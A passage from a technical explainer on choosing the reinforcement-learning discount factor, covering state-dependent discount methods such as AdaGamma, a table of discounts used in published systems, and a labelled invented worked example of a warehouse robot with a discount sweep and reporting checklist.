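But γ(s) is part of the target, so the network can reduce the error by changing the target without learning anything about the task. In a simulated navigation task, this made the discounts nearly identical in every state, at about 0.911. In a variant that measured the error on held-out data, the discounts fell to the minimum of 0.9. That variant scored 616 on Humanoid, compared with 5,371 for a fixed discount of 0.99.

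AdaGamma instead trains γ(s) so that r + γ(s)·V(s′) matches a return over several observed steps, calculated with a separate reference discount. The discounts then varied between states, and SAC's score on Humanoid rose to 6,908. A fixed discount of 0.98 scored 6,346, achieving almost two thirds of AdaGamma's improvement over the default. On Ant, AdaGamma scored 4,130 and the best fixed discount scored 3,779, a difference smaller than its standard error. AdaGamma also did better than standard SAC at recommending coupons in a four-week trial with about a million JD Logistics users.

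For an undiscounted task, state-dependent discounts carry the extra risk that an agent may avoid states with low discounts even when the best route runs through them. The weight on a later reward is the product of all the discounts along the way, so passing through ten states with γ(s) = 0.9 cuts the weight on all later rewards by 65%. The reference discount is also below 1, so AdaGamma's training target isn't the undiscounted return.

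Samiei and colleagues instead used a network to mix the values learned at ten fixed discounts. The agent kept earning most of the available reward as the task changed twice, but on the third task the mixture favoured poorly performing discounts in five of the ten runs. Like the other methods, this one has its own settings to choose in place of γ, and the designer should compare it with a well-tuned fixed discount.

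### Discounts in well-known systems

| System and year | Task | γ | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | Atari | 0.99 | 100 steps |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Dota 2 | 0.998 rising to 0.9998 | 450 rising to 6,300 steps |
| MuZero, 2020, and EfficientZero, 2021 | Atari | 0.997 | 333 steps |
| Agent57, 2020 | Atari | 0.99 to 0.9999, chosen by a bandit | 100 to 10,000 steps |
| BBF, 2023 | Atari | 0.97 rising to 0.997 | 33 rising to 333 steps |
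| TD-MPC2, 2023 | Simulated robots | 0.95 to 0.995, by formula | 20 to 200 steps |
| VAPO, 2025 | Mathematics answers | 1 | No limit |
| Kevin, 2025 | GPU programs | 0.4 per turn | 1.7 turns |
| Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning, 2026 | Simulated robots | 0.99 or 0.995 | 100 or 200 steps |
| PPO in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, 2026 | NetHack | 0.9995, the best in a sweep | 2,000 steps |
| AdaGamma, 2026 | Simulated robots | 0.9 to 0.999, by state | 10 to 1,000 steps |

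François-Lavet and colleagues give the value for DQN, Schwarzer and colleagues give the values for MuZero and EfficientZero, and *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives OpenAI Five's final value.

These settings are more useful as starting points than as evidence of the best γ, because a published γ depends on the step length, the rewards and the algorithm. Atari agents usually act 15 times per second, so a γ of 0.997 gives them a horizon of 22 seconds, but the same γ would give 44 seconds at OpenAI Five's step length. Newer systems don't all use a higher γ. The robot systems from 2023 and 2026 still mostly use horizons of a few hundred steps or fewer, while language models usually train without a discount.

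### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. A warehouse robot is scored on the number of parcels it delivers in one minute. It acts 20 times per second, so an episode lasts 1,200 steps. The one-minute limit is part of the task, so the policy and critic take the time left as an input, and the learner doesn't bootstrap after the last step.

The decision with the longest delay is whether to visit the charger. The detour reduces deliveries by 2 parcels, but about 400 steps later it prevents a slowdown that would reduce them by 5. The robot can therefore deliver 23 parcels if it charges, compared with 20 if it never does. The discounted return favors charging when γ exceeds (2/5)^(1/400) ≈ 0.9977, a horizon of about 437 steps.

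TD-MPC2's formula gives γ = 0.995 for this task. At that discount, the 5 later parcels are worth only 0.67, so the robot would not charge. The designer therefore tests horizons from 100 to 1,600 steps, doubling each time, as well as γ = 1. The designer runs each γ with three learning rates and ten seeds per rate. The table shows results at the best learning rate for each γ. The last column gives the critic's average overestimate of the discounted return.

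| γ | Horizon (steps) | Parcels, mean | Standard deviation | Seeds that learn to charge | Critic's overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 19.8 | 0.3 | 0 of 10 | 1% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 20.0 | 0.3 | 0 of 10 | 2% |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 21.1 | 1.5 | 4 of 10 | 3% |
| 0.99875 | 800 | 22.7 | 0.4 | 10 of 10 | 5% |
| 0.999375 | 1,600 | 22.4 | 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 14% |
| 1 | None | 20.3 | 2.9 | 8 of 10 | 45% |

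The first two discounts are too low, because no run learns to charge even though training is stable and the critic is accurate. At 0.9975 the critic is still accurate, but the learned policy varies across seeds. At this discount, which is just below the threshold, charging gives up 2 parcels for a discounted return of 1.84, so small errors determine which policy a run learns. The policy also varies across seeds at γ = 1, but there the critic's large overestimates suggest a learning problem.

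The choice is between discounts of 0.99875 and 0.999375. Their means differ by 0.3 parcels, with a standard error of about 0.34, so the sweep doesn't show which is better on average. The designer then trains two copies of each of the ten 0.99875 policies further, one at the same discount and one at 0.999375. Both groups reach 22.8 parcels, so the longer horizon gives no measurable improvement.

The designer chooses 0.99875 because its results are more consistent and its critic is more accurate. However, with this discount the robot would skip charging when it would save more than 2 but fewer than about 3.3 parcels, even though charging would be worthwhile. In a warehouse where such cases are common, 0.999375 would be safer. Ten fresh seeds at 0.99875 average 22.6 parcels, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the controller later runs at 50 steps per second, γ should become 0.99875^0.4 ≈ 0.9995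 to keep the horizon at 40 seconds.

The report on this robot should include:

- the undiscounted result on fresh seeds, with its spread and the number of seeds
- the training discount, the step length and the horizon in seconds
- every place where the code uses a discount, including the critic's targets, the advantage estimates, the weights on steps in the policy update and any reward shaping, together with the value of λ
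- whether the time limit is part of the task, whether the policy observes the time left, and what the learner does at the limit
- the whole sweep, including γ = 1 and the settings that failed, with the learning rates tried for each γ
- any schedule or automatic method that changed γ during training
- the longest delay that the horizon has to cover, and known cases in which the chosen γ would rank two actions wrongly
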